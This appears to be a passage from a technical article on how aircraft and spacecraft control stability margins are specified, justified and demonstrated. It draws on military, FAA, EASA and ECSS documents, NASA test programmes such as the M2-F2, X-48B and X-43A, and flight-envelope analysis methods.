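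The control system on Boeing's 747-8 kept a structural oscillation small but did not remove it completely, and a margin could not resolve the conflict with 25.629, which requires freedom from any such instability. In its *Special Conditions* for the aircraft, the FAA concluded that such a system could keep an oscillation of limited size at a safe level, and it wrote separate standards to permit it. The military specification already allowed small residual oscillations as part of its ordinary definition of stability.

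Garcia's list of future developments for civil certification includes active suppression of flutter that would otherwise grow without limit. Such a system would have to stabilise an airframe that is unstable within its design speeds. The FAA's 6 dB figure has no plus-or-minus sign, unlike the military one, so an authority approving such a system would need to specify that the margin covers decreases in gain as well as increases.

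### Electric vertical take-off aircraft

Electric vertical take-off aircraft use several rotors or fans for lift and often for control. In July 2019 EASA issued a special condition for small passenger-carrying aircraft of this type. It contains safety and design objectives but no methods of showing compliance, because the agency did not want to restrict new designs by prescribing technical solutions.

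EASA publishes the means of compliance separately and in stages. *Proposed Means of Compliance with the Special condition VTOL* covers how fly-by-wire systems should function, how to protect them from likely hazards and how to make the pilot aware of the control margin. EASA released the final version of *Fourth Publication of Means of Compliance with the Special Condition VTOL* on 11 July 2025. EASA says it gives priority to the subjects with the greatest effect on safety and the most urgent need for clarity.

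Control margin, which is easily confused with gain margin, is how much control the aircraft has left, for example how much more thrust the rotors can produce. An aircraft hovering with its motors at 95 percent of full thrust has little control margin, even if its feedback loop could tolerate a doubling of gain in small motions. The two are connected because a motor at full thrust lowers the effective loop gain, as any actuator at its limit does.

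EASA has proposed using pilots' ratings to assess the handling of these aircraft. The manufacturer has to reach a minimum rating in each phase of flight and in every condition more likely than one in a billion. EASA suggests the Cooper-Harper scale, on which test pilots rate an aircraft from 1 to 10 according to how well they can perform a task and how much effort it takes. The method covers failures and bad weather more systematically than a few test flights in good conditions, but a pilot's rating does not measure how far the loop is from instability.

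When a requirement sets an objective but no method, more than one set of margins may be acceptable. A manufacturer could propose the table in AS94900, the industry standard that succeeded the military specification. If EASA accepted it, those margins would apply to that manufacturer's project, and a competitor could propose different ones.

### Spacecraft

European space projects use standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry. ECSS's *Control performance guidelines* (2010) defines a stability margin as the "maximum excursion of the parameters describing a given system" for which the system remains stable. These parameters include gain and phase, but would also include a satellite's mass or the stiffness of its solar panels. The definition does not set a minimum margin.

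The handbook covers all control systems in space projects, including those that regulate temperature or move a robotic arm, except launch systems. It distinguishes stability robustness, which means a system remains stable under uncertainties of a defined size, from performance robustness, which means it also still meets its performance requirements. A space telescope whose pointing loop is stable but too slow to hold a star in view has only stability robustness.

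Besides gain, phase and delay margins, ECSS lists the modulus margin among the usual measures. This is the shortest distance between Nyquist's curve of L and the point −1. Gain and phase margins each measure the distance in one direction, while the modulus margin, m, measures it in whichever direction is shortest. It guarantees minimum values for both of the others:

gain margin ≥ 1 / (1 − m), phase margin ≥ 2 arcsin(m/2).

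The first formula holds because the point on the real axis that a gain increase moves onto −1 starts at least m away from it. The second holds because L has magnitude 1 at the crossover frequency, so its distance from −1 is twice the sine of half the phase margin. A modulus margin of 0.5 guarantees a gain margin of 2, or 6 dB, but a phase margin of only 29 degrees.

Adequate gain and phase margins do not guarantee an adequate modulus margin. The bank-angle autopilot with a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 45 degrees has a modulus margin of only 0.45. Its phase margin is measured at the crossover frequency of 3 radians per second and its gain margin at 6, but the curve comes closest to −1 at about 5, so neither margin captures the closest approach. A project that required a modulus margin of 0.5 would reject this autopilot, although it just meets the usual military requirement.

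### Which numbers recur

The figures for aircraft are easiest to compare by the type of motion they cover.

| Document or practice | Motion and speed | Gain margin | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-F-9490D (1975) | From 0.06 Hz to first structural mode, operational speeds | ±6 dB | ±45° |
| MIL-F-9490D (1975) | Above first structural mode, operational speeds | ±8 dB | ±60° |
| MIL-F-9490D (1975) | Above first structural mode, limit airspeed | ±6 dB | ±45° |
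| FAA guidance (2024) | Structural modes, up to design dive speed | 6 dB | ±60° |
| EASA review items, as reported by Garcia | Structural modes | 6 dB | ±60° |

Every document in the table includes a gain margin of 6 dB. Engineers usually quote it with a phase margin of 45 degrees, but the civil guidance on structural stability uses 60 degrees, as the Air Force does for structural modes at operational speeds. The Air Force also requires a gain margin of 8 dB at those speeds, which the civil guidance does not. A structural mode with a peak loop gain of 0.45 has a gain margin of 6.9 dB, which is enough for the FAA at any speed and for the Air Force at limit airspeed, but not for the Air Force at operational speeds.

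The civil and military documents also both allow the margin to fall to zero at 15 percent above the highest design speed, and both describe the remaining requirement as stability "at nominal gain and phase". The similar wording suggests that the FAA's figures come from the military ones or share a source with them.

EASA's agreement with the FAA adds little independent support, because the two authorities deliberately keep their versions of 25.629 in line. But EASA has applied the 6 dB and 60 degree requirements to particular aircraft, which shows that they are practical for structural modes. Whether 6 dB is the right gain margin depends on how much a real aircraft's gain differs from its predicted value, and none of the civil documents gives data on that.

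## How the numbers were justified

When the Air Force issued MIL-F-9490D in 1975, it justified the margins mainly by the record of earlier aircraft. For the 6 dB rule at zero airspeed, it also cited NASA tests of experimental aircraft. It listed the errors a margin has to absorb but did not calculate 6 dB or 45 degrees from them. Those values have no special status in control theory either.

### The record of earlier aircraft

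The Air Force described its margins as "in the range of values used in previous successful procurements". It considered them the minimum needed to keep aircraft largely free of trouble in service. It did not name the earlier aircraft or state their margins.

A service record is useful evidence because an aircraft that has flown for ten years has been exposed to real combinations of errors, including errors nobody thought to analyse. The values also seem to have been achievable with existing practice, since the older C-5A met them in full and the YF-17 in part.

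A list of successful aircraft cannot show the smallest gain margin that is enough. If ten successful aircraft had gain margins between 5 and 14 dB, a requirement of 6, 8 or 10 dB would fall within that range. To find the minimum, the Air Force would also have needed the margins of aircraft that had oscillated in service. Successive aircraft also may not be independent evidence. A company that reused 6 dB from its last aircraft tested that number again without finding out whether 4 dB would have worked.

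### NASA's ground and flight tests

The evidence for the zero-airspeed rule came from NASA's Flight Research Center in California. Painter and Sitterle (1972), in *Ground and flight test methods for determining limit cycle and structural resonance*, reported criteria that the centre had applied to the X-15 rocket plane and three lifting bodies, which are wingless aircraft that get their lift from the shape of the fuselage.

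Their criterion for structural oscillations limits the gain of the stability augmentation system in flight to 50 percent of the gain at which the aircraft can sustain such an oscillation on the ground. Doubling the gain is a 6 dB change, so an aircraft that meets the criterion has a gain margin of at least 6 dB against that oscillation.

NASA was trying to prevent the kind of vibration that occurred during the X-15's first 45 flights. The aircraft's control surfaces began to vibrate at their structural frequencies, and the stability augmentation system kept the vibration going. The horizontal tail surfaces had very little natural damping. Because they were swept back, their vibration also made the fuselage roll back and forth, and the system could sense this motion and respond to it.

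Painter and Kock's *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the M2-F2 Lifting Body Flight Control System* describes how NASA tested for the same problem on the M2-F2, a single-seat lifting body that was about 22 feet long and weighed 6,000 pounds. NASA was using it to study how a returning spacecraft might manoeuvre and land. Its stability augmentation system sensed rotation rates in pitch, roll and yaw and moved the control surfaces to damp the rotation. The pilot could set the gain for each axis on a selector numbered 0 to 10. At position 10, the system moved the surface 1 degree for every degree per second of rotation.

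For the resonance test, the engineers left the vehicle on its wheels, set a high gain and shook the vehicle by hand. The gyroscopes sensed the vibration, and their signals moved the control surfaces, which shook the vehicle again. A 30 Hz oscillation continued after the engineers stopped shaking it. The main cause was the light framework that held the gyroscopes. The frequency was well above anything the system needed to control, but the engineers judged that the oscillation could have broken the structure.

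The unmodified vehicle went into a sustained oscillation in pitch and roll with the selector at position 5, a gain of 0.5. The 50 percent rule would therefore have limited it to a gain of 0.25. NASA measured damping in flights with gains of 0.4 in roll and 0.6 in pitch, so the vehicle needed a modification before it could fly with those settings.

The engineers stiffened the gyroscope mounting and added a filter that weakened signals above 2 Hz. At 30 Hz, a filter of this type passes only about a fifteenth of the signal. It also delays slower signals, by 14 degrees at 0.5 Hz. With this lag, the pitch bandwidth fell from 6.2 to 2.6 Hz. NASA defined bandwidth as the frequency at which the path from gyroscope to control surface lags by 90 degrees. A filter tuned narrowly to 30 Hz would have allowed higher gains, but it was complicated to install and the flights did not need those gains.

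NASA set the highest flight gain of the modified system at half the resonance gain. Painter and Kock justify this ratio by experience and refer to the earlier work on the X-15. They call the resulting safety margin reasonable and say it had proved satisfactory so far. The M2-F2 never sustained a structural oscillation in flight.

NASA used a separate ground test for limit cycles, which friction and slack in the controls can produce. The engineers connected the vehicle's real control system to an analog computer that simulated the airframe as an integrator, as in the bank-angle autopilot. An integrator gives 90 degrees of lag, which the engineers regarded as conservative because the airframe's real lag was probably smaller. Filters, actuators and linkages supplied the rest of the 180 degrees of lag needed for a limit cycle.

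The limit was 0.5 degrees of commanded control-surface movement, measured from peak to peak. This movement equals the system's gain multiplied by the peak-to-peak swing in the rate of rotation, so at a gain of 0.5 the limit allows a swing of 1 degree per second. Limit cycles appeared during the M2-F2's approaches to landing, but they did not affect its handling, and their sizes agreed well with the ground tests.

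That agreement is a reason to trust ground tests of the control system, but it does not confirm the factor of 2. The M2-F2 had no sustained structural oscillation in flight, so NASA could not compare the gain that would have caused one in flight with the gain that had caused one on the ground. A factor of 1.2 might have been enough if the two gains were equal, and a factor of 2 might have been barely enough if the gain in flight was much lower. The vehicle also provided little evidence, because a landing accident damaged it extensively on its sixteenth flight.

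Painter and Sitterle had broader evidence, with four types of aircraft and both ground and flight data, and report that the criteria worked on all of them. Their result directly supports the Air Force's zero-airspeed rule, because both concern an oscillation of a parked aircraft. It gives much weaker support to the other numbers in the military table, because NASA's rule covers only increases in gain, contains no phase margin and applies to structural oscillations. A requirement for a pitch loop at 400 knots to tolerate half or double its gain and 45 degrees of phase change needs some other justification.

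NASA measured the gain that would destabilise the actual vehicle, so its factor of 2 (6 dB) mainly covered the change from ground to flight, when the landing gear no longer supports the aircraft and air flows over its surfaces. A contractor who calculates the margin from a model also has to cover the model's errors, so the same 6 dB gives less protection.

### The case for 12 dB

The Air Force knew of a stricter proposal. In 1973, the final report on its Survivable Flight Control System programme, which flew an F-4 fighter with fly-by-wire controls, recommended a margin of 12 dB. This is a factor of 4, so an aircraft that resonated on the ground at a gain of 1 could fly with a gain of at most 0.25, compared with 0.5 under NASA's rule.

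The Air Force mentioned both recommendations and adopted 6 dB without explaining why. The recommendations may differ because a loop failure has different consequences in different aircraft. The M2-F2's stick moved the hydraulic valves through cables and rods, and the pilot could switch off the stability augmentation. Pilots found the pitch damping adequate without it and the roll and yaw damping less acceptable. In a fly-by-wire aircraft without a mechanical backup, the pilot depends on the electronic system for control, which would justify a larger margin.

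If that was the reason, a fixed 6 dB for every loop is hard to defend. The military table varies the margin with frequency and airspeed but does not distinguish a loop that smooths the ride from one that keeps an unstable aircraft in the air. Only a contractor who chooses the alternative analysis has to consider how critical the loop's function is.

### The errors a margin has to cover

A margin could also be based on an estimate of the errors. Contractors have to consider errors such as manufacturing tolerances and wear in their own analysis. The Air Force also included changes in temperature and power supply, and mistakes mechanics make when calibrating, installing or adjusting equipment. Contractors also analyse and test an aircraft at only a limited number of speeds, altitudes and loadings, so its behaviour between those points may differ from what they expect.

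Later modifications add to these errors. The Air Force had found that most aircraft receive a series of small changes after they enter service, and that together these can greatly change the stability margins over several years. It wanted the original margin to absorb some of this change, so that the control system would not need redesigning after every modification. For instance, ten modifications that each change the loop gain by 0.3 dB would typically add up to about 1 dB if each is equally likely to raise or lower the gain. If they all raise it, the total is 3 dB, or half of a 6 dB margin.

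The table requires more margin for structural modes than for slow motions because engineers can correct low-frequency errors more easily during testing. When an aircraft pitches too slowly or rolls too sharply, they can usually measure the error and adjust the controller, so most low-frequency errors disappear before the aircraft enters service. High-frequency errors are harder to identify because ground mock-ups only approximate the aircraft, flight-test time is short, and the usual instruments may not measure small, fast motions well. This difference does not explain why the figures are 4.5, 6 and 8 dB instead of, for example, 3, 6 and 12 dB.

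The Air Force explained the smaller margins at limit airspeed differently. It was willing to accept less stability or poorer performance outside the operational envelope, so it based these margins on acceptable risk rather than an estimate of error. Engineers probably know less about an aircraft's behaviour at its limit airspeed than at its normal speeds, so a margin based only on estimated error would be larger there. The smaller margin makes sense if the aircraft rarely flies that fast.

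### From a tolerance to a margin

Engineers can calculate the margin needed to cover some of these errors. A 1971 study for the Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory calculated the gain and phase margins needed to cover tolerances in structural frequencies. In 1975 the Air Force suggested that contractors could use similar analyses at all frequencies, based on the accuracy of their models and on how thoroughly they planned to investigate wear, ageing and unusual conditions.

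An error in a structural frequency matters because designers often tune a filter to it. The filter in the example of the 5 Hz fighter weakens signals most at one frequency and less on either side. Setting 2ζ to 0.2 lets through a fifth of the signal at 5 Hz. If the real mode has x times the frequency that the designer expected, the filter multiplies its signal by

F = (1 − x² + 0.2jx) / (1 − x² + jx),

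where j is the square root of −1. The size of F gives the gain, and its angle gives the phase shift. A mode that is slower than expected passes the filter at a point where it is less effective.

| Actual frequency | Fraction of signal passed | Increase in gain | Extra lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 Hz, as predicted | 0.20 | 0 dB | 0° |
| 4.75 Hz | 0.22 | 1.0 dB | 21° |
| 4.50 Hz | 0.28 | 3.1 dB | 35° |
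| 4.00 Hz | 0.45 | 7.0 dB | 42° |

This example assumes that the rest of the loop has the same gain and phase at all these frequencies, and that the designer relies on keeping the loop gain below 1 for stability. With the 8 dB gain margin that the Air Force requires for structural modes, the loop stays stable even if the mode's frequency is 20 percent lower than predicted. With only 6 dB, the loop gain at 4 Hz would exceed 1 and stability would depend on the phase.

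The margin needed to cover an error in the mode's frequency depends on the filter. With a filter that has the same denominator but reduces the signal at 5 Hz to a twentieth, a mode only 5 percent slower than expected raises the gain by 7.1 dB. One designer may therefore need 8 dB to cover a 20 percent error in frequency, while another needs almost as much to cover 5 percent. A fixed margin does not account for these differences, which is a good argument for the contractor's own analysis.

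The earlier pitch-loop calculation derived a margin from the spread of gain errors. Reversing it gives the spread of errors that the fixed requirements allow for. If the chance of exceeding the margin is 1 in 10,000, a 6 dB gain margin corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.5 dB, or about 19 percent in gain, and an 8 dB margin corresponds to about 27 percent. A 45-degree phase margin corresponds to a standard deviation of 11.6 degrees.

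Those figures are believable when engineers know an aircraft's aerodynamics only roughly, but too large when they have tested it extensively. The Air Force published no measured distribution of gain and phase errors with its requirement, so the comparison can show only that 6 dB and 45 degrees are not absurd. No derivation is stated for the rule that a contractor's analysis may not reduce a margin below 50 percent of the fixed value, or for the 1.5 dB allowance for wear.

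### What theory can justify

Each margin determines the factor by which the loop multiplies a disturbance at a particular frequency. At the crossover frequency, the factor is 1/(2 sin(φ/2)), where φ is the phase margin. At the frequency where the lag is 180 degrees, it is 1/(1 − 1/g), where g is the gain margin as a ratio.

| Phase margin | Disturbance at crossover multiplied by | Gain margin | Disturbance at 180° lag multiplied by |
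|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.93 | 4.5 dB | 2.47 |
| 45° | 1.31 | 6 dB | 2.00 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 8 dB | 1.66 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 12 dB | 1.33 |

Both effects shrink smoothly as the margins grow, with no sudden improvement at 45 degrees or 6 dB. A phase margin of 60 degrees is the closest to a natural boundary, because below it feedback amplifies disturbances at the crossover frequency. Designers who chose 45 degrees accepted an increase of about 30 percent in those disturbances.

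A result in optimal control comes closer to the military numbers. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman showed that controllers that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort keep Nyquist's curve at least 1 unit from the point −1. The formulas for the modulus margin then give a phase margin of at least 60 degrees, and the system stays stable if the gain rises by any amount or falls by up to 6 dB. These guarantees require a perfect model and perfect measurement of every changing quantity in the aircraft. Kalman's 6 dB figure also applies to a reduction in gain, whereas NASA's rule concerns an increase. The Air Force did not mention this result among its reasons, and the match at 6 dB may well be a coincidence.

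Theory also shows why a specification cannot simply demand a very large phase margin. In a 1945 book on feedback amplifiers, Hendrik Bode of Bell Telephone Laboratories related phase lag to how quickly the loop gain falls as frequency rises. In the simplest loops, a steady fall of 20 dB for each tenfold increase in frequency gives a lag of 90 degrees, and a fall of 40 dB gives 180 degrees. A phase margin of 45 degrees therefore limits the fall to 30 dB per tenfold increase, and a margin of 60 degrees limits it to 26.7 dB.

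Raising the phase margin from 45 to 60 degrees leaves the loop gain 3.3 dB higher at a structural mode at ten times the crossover frequency. This reduces the gain margin at that mode unless the designer lowers the crossover frequency or filters the mode separately. Bode's relation gives the rate of exchange between the two margins, but it is not enough to set the values for every aircraft, because the best compromise depends on the aircraft's structural modes and how uncertain they are.

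### Accident records and the reliability requirement

The Air Force used much more data to justify another requirement in the same specification, a limit on the probability of losing an aircraft through a flight control failure during one flight. It derived the limit from accident records that began in January 1962, or when the aircraft was introduced if that was later, and ended in May 1973. The table shows major accidents caused primarily by a material failure in the flight control system. The numbers of accidents are calculated from the published rates.

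| Aircraft | Flights | Accidents | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-52, C-135 and C-141 | 1.83 million | 1 | 0.55 |
| F-4 fighter | 2.56 million | 14 | 5.5 |
| H-1, H-3, H-43 and H-53 helicopters | 1.04 million | 2 | 1.9 |

The Air Force looked at accidents from all causes and found three distinct levels of safety, one each for large aircraft, fighters and helicopters. It used these findings to set reliability requirements for each type.

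The derivation still involved judgement. The Air Force left out the F-111, which had about nine times as many accidents per flight from flight control failures as the F-4, because it did not consider the aircraft typical of its fighter operations. The rate for large aircraft is based on a single accident, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 3 accidents per million flights. But anyone who disagrees with the requirement can see which aircraft and how many flights it was based on, and can recalculate it with newer data.

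A contractor can also translate a reliability requirement into a requirement for each part. The Air Force gave the example of an actuating system with a hydraulic actuator and an emergency pneumatic one. The two together may fail no more than 9 times in 100 million flights. If flights last 1.5 hours and the hydraulic actuator fails twice in 10,000 hours, the pneumatic actuator may also fail twice in 10,000 hours, provided mechanics check both before every flight. If they check the pneumatic actuator only once every 30 flight hours, it has to be about ten times more reliable, because it could already have failed when the crew needs it.

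Neither the Air Force nor NASA offered a similar calculation for stability margins. In their justifications, neither estimated how many aircraft the Air Force would lose with a margin of 4 dB or save with one of 8 dB. A contractor who asks to reduce a margin from 6 to 5 dB can say how much simpler the controller would become, but not how much the risk would increase.

The accident records could not have shown how much margin was needed, because accidents are sorted by which system had a material failure, and a feedback loop can become unstable even when every part is intact. An investigator might then attribute the accident to the pilot, or to the airframe if the oscillation broke it.

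Accidents caused by inadequate margins are also too rare to show whether a larger margin prevents them. If a tenth of the F-4's 14 flight control accidents had come from such margins, and raising the margin from 6 to 8 dB would have prevented half of those, the expected number over 4.1 million flight hours would have fallen from 1.4 to 0.7. The Air Force would have needed roughly 70 million flight hours with each margin, about 17 times the F-4's record, to distinguish that difference from chance.

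Oscillations that pilots survive and report are probably much more common than crashes, and they better measure whether aircraft meet the Air Force's stated aim of largely trouble-free service. Comparing the number of these reports for each type of aircraft with its measured margins could have shown at what margins trouble begins, without waiting for accidents. The Air Force included no such comparison in its reasons for the 1975 margins.

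## How compliance is shown on the ground and in flight

In 1975 the Air Force expected most contractors to demonstrate their gain and phase margins by analysis. Engineers also simulate the aircraft, run its control hardware on a bench, test the aircraft on the ground and measure its margins in flight. The later steps include more of the real aircraft but cover fewer flight conditions, so engineers mostly use them to check the analysis.

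### Analysis and simulation

The invented fighter's pitch loop has its crossover at 0.5 Hz and a structural mode at 5 Hz. The designers choose ten speeds, six altitudes and four loadings, and write equations of motion for each of the 240 combinations. They linearise the equations, treating every response as proportional to its cause. For each case they calculate L over the whole range of frequencies and read off the margins. In this example, the smallest pitch phase margin is 46 degrees, just above the required 45.

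That result depends on what the designers put in the model. The Air Force let each contractor decide how complex its model should be but required the contractor to describe it in its development plan. If the fighter's designers overlook a 0.02-second computer delay, their model omits 3.6 degrees of lag at 0.5 Hz. The true phase margin is then about 42 degrees, and the aircraft does not comply.

Linear analysis also ignores effects that depend on the size of the motion. An actuator that can move a surface at 40 degrees per second can follow a 0.5 Hz wave of up to 13 degrees either side of neutral, but only 1.3 degrees at 5 Hz. In very small motions, slack and friction matter more than the speed limit.

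The Air Force therefore advised contractors to repeat the linear analysis using the components' gain and phase for small, medium and large motions. They could instead simulate the motion over time with the nonlinear parts included, and measure the frequency response at several amplitudes. The Air Force suggested that they might use both methods, because linear models usually represented structural bending better and simulations represented the nonlinear parts better.

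Simulation can also show the minimum performance a component needs. Designers of the American supersonic transport used it to find the slowest actuators that would still be acceptable in a landing approach through heavy turbulence. These were slower than the usual rule allowed, which required a control surface to travel from stop to stop in one second. They then checked that the system could still move the surfaces fast enough after any combination of failures that left the aircraft safe to control.

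### Hardware benches and parked aircraft

On a hardware bench, engineers connect the real computers, sensors and actuators to a simulated airframe. *X-48B Flight-Test Progress Overview* (Risch, Cosentino and colleagues) describes such a bench for the X-48B, a remotely piloted, 8.5 percent scale model of an aircraft whose wings blend into its body. The bench contained all the control system hardware and most of the important instruments, and the team used it to check new software and how the parts worked together.

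Engineers would find the overlooked delay in the fighter's computer on a bench by sending a sine wave through the computer and the actuator and measuring the lag. A bench test would miss a problem that depends on how the airframe bends, because the airframe is still represented only by equations.

In a ground structural-coupling test, engineers switch on the feedback in the complete aircraft and look for self-sustaining oscillations. The NASA test behind the 6 dB rule at zero airspeed was this type of test. The B-52's 4.2 Hz oscillation also appeared in a ground test.

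The Air Force used the B-52 to show that an analysis of such a loop must include the inertia of the control column and the characteristics of the mechanism that gives the pilot artificial control forces. For some aircraft, it must also include the pilot's mass, because a pilot holding the column can become part of the oscillating system.

A ground test reproduces the structure and the control hardware but not the airflow, so moving the fighter's elevator does not pitch the nose. The test therefore cannot measure the margin of the 0.5 Hz pitch motion.

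### Why the Air Force relied on analysis

Engineers can measure a gain margin in flight by raising the gain until the aircraft starts to oscillate, but this is dangerous and usually gives only the margin of the lowest-frequency mode. That mode tends to become unstable first, which prevents the test from reaching the margins of the other modes.

Suppose the fighter's pitch motion becomes unstable when the gain rises by 7 dB, and its structural mode when the gain rises by 9 dB. The aircraft complies, because the requirements are 6 dB for pitch motion and 8 dB for the structural mode. But the test has to stop at 7 dB, when the nose begins to oscillate. It therefore can't confirm that the structural mode has the required 8 dB margin, only that its margin is more than 7 dB.

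The military table makes this problem more common because it requires the largest margins at the highest frequencies. To prove the 8 dB margin by raising the gain, a contractor would need every slower mode to have more than 8 dB as well. In an analysis, the contractor can calculate each mode's margin separately.

### The evidence for the YF-17 and the C-5A

Between April 1976 and January 1977, Northrop and Lockheed compared the YF-17 and C-5A with the new specification, using results from earlier analyses, ground tests and flight tests. They judged each requirement against their own aircraft and recorded whether the requirement's wording should change and whether the Air Force's user guide needed more explanation.

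The engineers had meant to judge only whether the requirements were practicable, accurate and complete. According to the Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory, they found it hard to keep to those criteria and sometimes also considered whether a manufacturer could demonstrate compliance. For stability margins, the study recommended changing the paragraph and adding text to the guide. The detailed reasoning is in two further volumes, one for each aircraft.

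Northrop also recommended a fuller definition of ground test techniques, and Lockheed considered the requirement for test instruments too lenient. Lockheed found that the C-5A complied fully with the stability margins, but it based this finding on data from a programme that was not designed to measure every margin in the new table.

### Measuring margins without approaching instability

Engineers can measure the margins in flight while leaving the gain at its design value. They add a small known wave, u, to the command that the controller sends to a control surface. The aircraft responds, the sensors detect the response, and the controller sends a further command, y, at the same frequency. The surface therefore receives x = u + y. One trip around the loop multiplies x by L and reverses its sign, so y = −Lx and

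L = −y / x.

Engineers call this the broken-loop frequency response because it is the L they would measure by cutting the loop, even though the loop stays closed throughout the test.

Suppose that, at some frequency, u has an amplitude of 0.5 degrees and the flight recorder shows amplitudes of 1 degree for x and 0.5 degrees for y, with all three in phase. L is then −0.5. The gain would have to double before the aircraft became unstable at that frequency, so the gain margin is 6 dB. To find the phase margin, engineers find the frequency where x and y have the same amplitude and measure the phase angle between them.

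The added wave has to be stronger than the movements caused by turbulence. With no added wave, x and y are the same signal, and the formula gives L = −1 however stable the aircraft is. Engineers therefore check the coherence, a number from 0 to 1 that indicates how much of the output a linear response to the input can explain. Noise, nonlinear parts and other inputs reduce it.

The traditional test signal is a frequency sweep, a single wave whose frequency gradually rises. A pilot often makes it by hand, one control axis at a time, while holding speed and altitude constant. A multisine saves time by combining many waves of different frequencies. If 25 equal waves peaked at the same moment, their sum would be 25 times as high as one wave, so engineers stagger the waves to keep the combined peak low.

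*Real-Time Stability Margin Estimation for the X-48B Blended-Wing Body* sets out a plan for exciting roll, pitch and yaw together. Each axis has its own 25 frequencies between 1 and 75 radians per second, so that engineers can separate the responses. The signal lasts 19 seconds, or three cycles of the slowest wave. The aircraft's computer adds the waves to the roll, pitch and yaw commands before dividing those commands among the 20 control surfaces.

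An engineer on the ground analysed the X-48B's margins while the aircraft was still flying. The team completed these tests on 11 of the first 39 flights, between July 2007 and November 2008. They compared the margins with those from the simulation before allowing the aircraft into new flight conditions. *In-Flight Stability Analysis of the X-48B Aircraft* (Regan, 2008) calls the analysis critical to this early expansion of the flight envelope.

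### Predicted and measured margins on the X-43A

*Tailored Excitation for Frequency Response Measurement Applied to the X-43A Flight Vehicle* (Baumann, 2007) quantifies how closely predictions matched the margins in flight. NASA built the X-43A, an unmanned aircraft about 12 feet long, to test an engine for hypersonic flight. Two flew successfully in 2004, reaching 6.8 and 9.6 times the speed of sound. After each engine test, the aircraft slowed continuously as it glided down to the Pacific Ocean, which left little time to measure its margins at any one speed.

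The flight computer added 35 waves to each of the elevator, aileron and rudder commands, at frequencies from about 0.2 to 6.8 Hz, with no frequency shared between commands. Engineers limited the test signals to 50 degrees per second of surface movement, about half the actuators' maximum, so that the aircraft could still manoeuvre. They repeated the test at whole Mach numbers, from 5 down to 2 on the first of the two flights and from 8 down to 2 on the second.

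| Loop and flight | Speed | Difference in gain margin | Difference in phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator, Mach 6.8 flight | Mach 5 to 3 | Generally up to 1.6 dB | Generally up to 5° |
| Elevator, Mach 9.6 flight | Mach 8 to 5 | Up to 2.5 dB | Up to 2° |
| Aileron, Mach 6.8 flight | Mach 5 to 3 | Generally up to 1.4 dB | Generally up to 10° |
| Aileron, Mach 6.8 flight | Mach 2 | Up to 4.25 dB | Up to 12° |
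| Aileron, Mach 9.6 flight | Mach 7 | About 2.5 dB | About 7° |
| Rudder, Mach 9.6 flight | Mach 8 | Nearly 6 dB | Not measured |
| Rudder, Mach 9.6 flight | Lower speeds | Generally up to 2.5 dB | Not measured |

Most of the differences between predicted and measured margins are less than half of a 6 dB or 45-degree margin. For the elevator between Mach 8 and Mach 5, and for the aileron on the Mach 6.8 flight, the measured gain margins were larger than predicted, so those errors were in the safe direction. Baumann concludes that engineers understood the aircraft well.

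The error of nearly 6 dB for the X-43A's rudder at Mach 8 is a reason for caution, because an error that large in the unsafe direction would use up the usual gain margin. In the yaw loop of the JUH-60A research helicopter, the predicted gain margin was 13.2 dB, but the margin in flight was 5.5 dB. On the X-43A, engineers believe that air was flowing through the engine after the inlet door had closed. They did not know how it got in, and neither their simulation nor their linear model could represent it.

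NASA could not calculate the rudder's margins from the Mach 6.8 flight because the coherence for the rudder was too low. Engineers had found the same problem in simulation a few months earlier, but it was too late to correct the test signals. On the next flight, the computer tested the rudder and the ailerons at alternate Mach numbers, and coherence rose above the accepted minimum of 0.8. Baumann could not explain why the two tests had interfered with each other.

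Even the improved rudder test gave an infinite phase margin, which taken literally would mean that no delay could destabilise the loop. The rudder's crossover frequency, where the loop gain is 1, was near the bottom of the tested range, and the analysis did not find it.

Later work has aimed to speed up these tests and track margins that change in flight. In *Frequency Response Estimation for Multiple Aircraft Control Loops*, Grauer (2023) obtained responses with the loop broken at the actuators and at the sensors from a single 60-second manoeuvre in a simulation of the X-59. In flight tests of the Bat-4, a small aircraft, Grauer tracked margins using only the latest 20 seconds of data and no prior model of the aircraft. The tests included a jammed tail surface and an added delay in the commands. After a sudden failure, a 20-second window still includes data from before the failure, so the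 estimate takes time to reflect the new margin.

### From test points to the whole flight envelope

An aircraft has to be stable throughout its flight envelope, the full range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres allowed, but flight tests can sample only a small part of it. The X-48B could be flown with two arrangements of the wing's leading edge, three weights and three centre-of-gravity positions, or 18 combinations. The team flew seven of them in 39 flights.

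The X-48B team began at moderate speeds in nearly straight and level flight, then gradually extended the permitted airspeed, angle of attack and sideslip, updating the simulator with flight data. If the measured margins match the predicted ones at the tested points, engineers have a reason to trust the model between them. This holds only if the model leaves out nothing important between those points.

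A simple autopilot shows what can happen between two points. The force on a control surface grows with the square of airspeed, so the computer should reduce its own gain to a quarter when the speed doubles from 200 to 400 knots. Suppose the computer stores the correct gains for these two speeds and draws a straight line between them. The loop gain, relative to its value at 200 knots, is then

x² (1.75 − 0.75x),

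where x is the airspeed divided by 200 knots. This equals 1 at both ends but reaches 1.41 at 311 knots. An autopilot with a gain margin of 6 dB at 200 and 400 knots therefore has only 3 dB at 311 knots. Engineers who analysed only the two stored speeds would approve it.

Checking more points would reveal the problem, but the number of cases grows quickly. Ten values of each of five quantities, such as speed, altitude, weight, centre of gravity and actuator delay, make 100,000 cases. Ten quantities make 10 billion, which would take a computer about three years at a hundredth of a second per case.

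A worst-case search avoids checking every case. The computer starts from one case, changes the quantities slightly, moves to whichever nearby case has the smaller margin, and repeats. In the autopilot example, a search that starts at 250 knots ends at 311 knots. With more quantities, a search may stop at a case that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall, so engineers run it from many starting points. A single bad case proves that the aircraft fails the requirement, but a search that finds none cannot rule one out.

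Random sampling, known as Monte Carlo simulation, gives a statistical result instead. If 3,000 randomly chosen cases all meet the requirement, engineers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases fail. This holds only if the random choices match the conditions the aircraft will fly in. The result is also weak evidence about a narrow range of speeds that the aircraft rarely enters but has to fly through safely.

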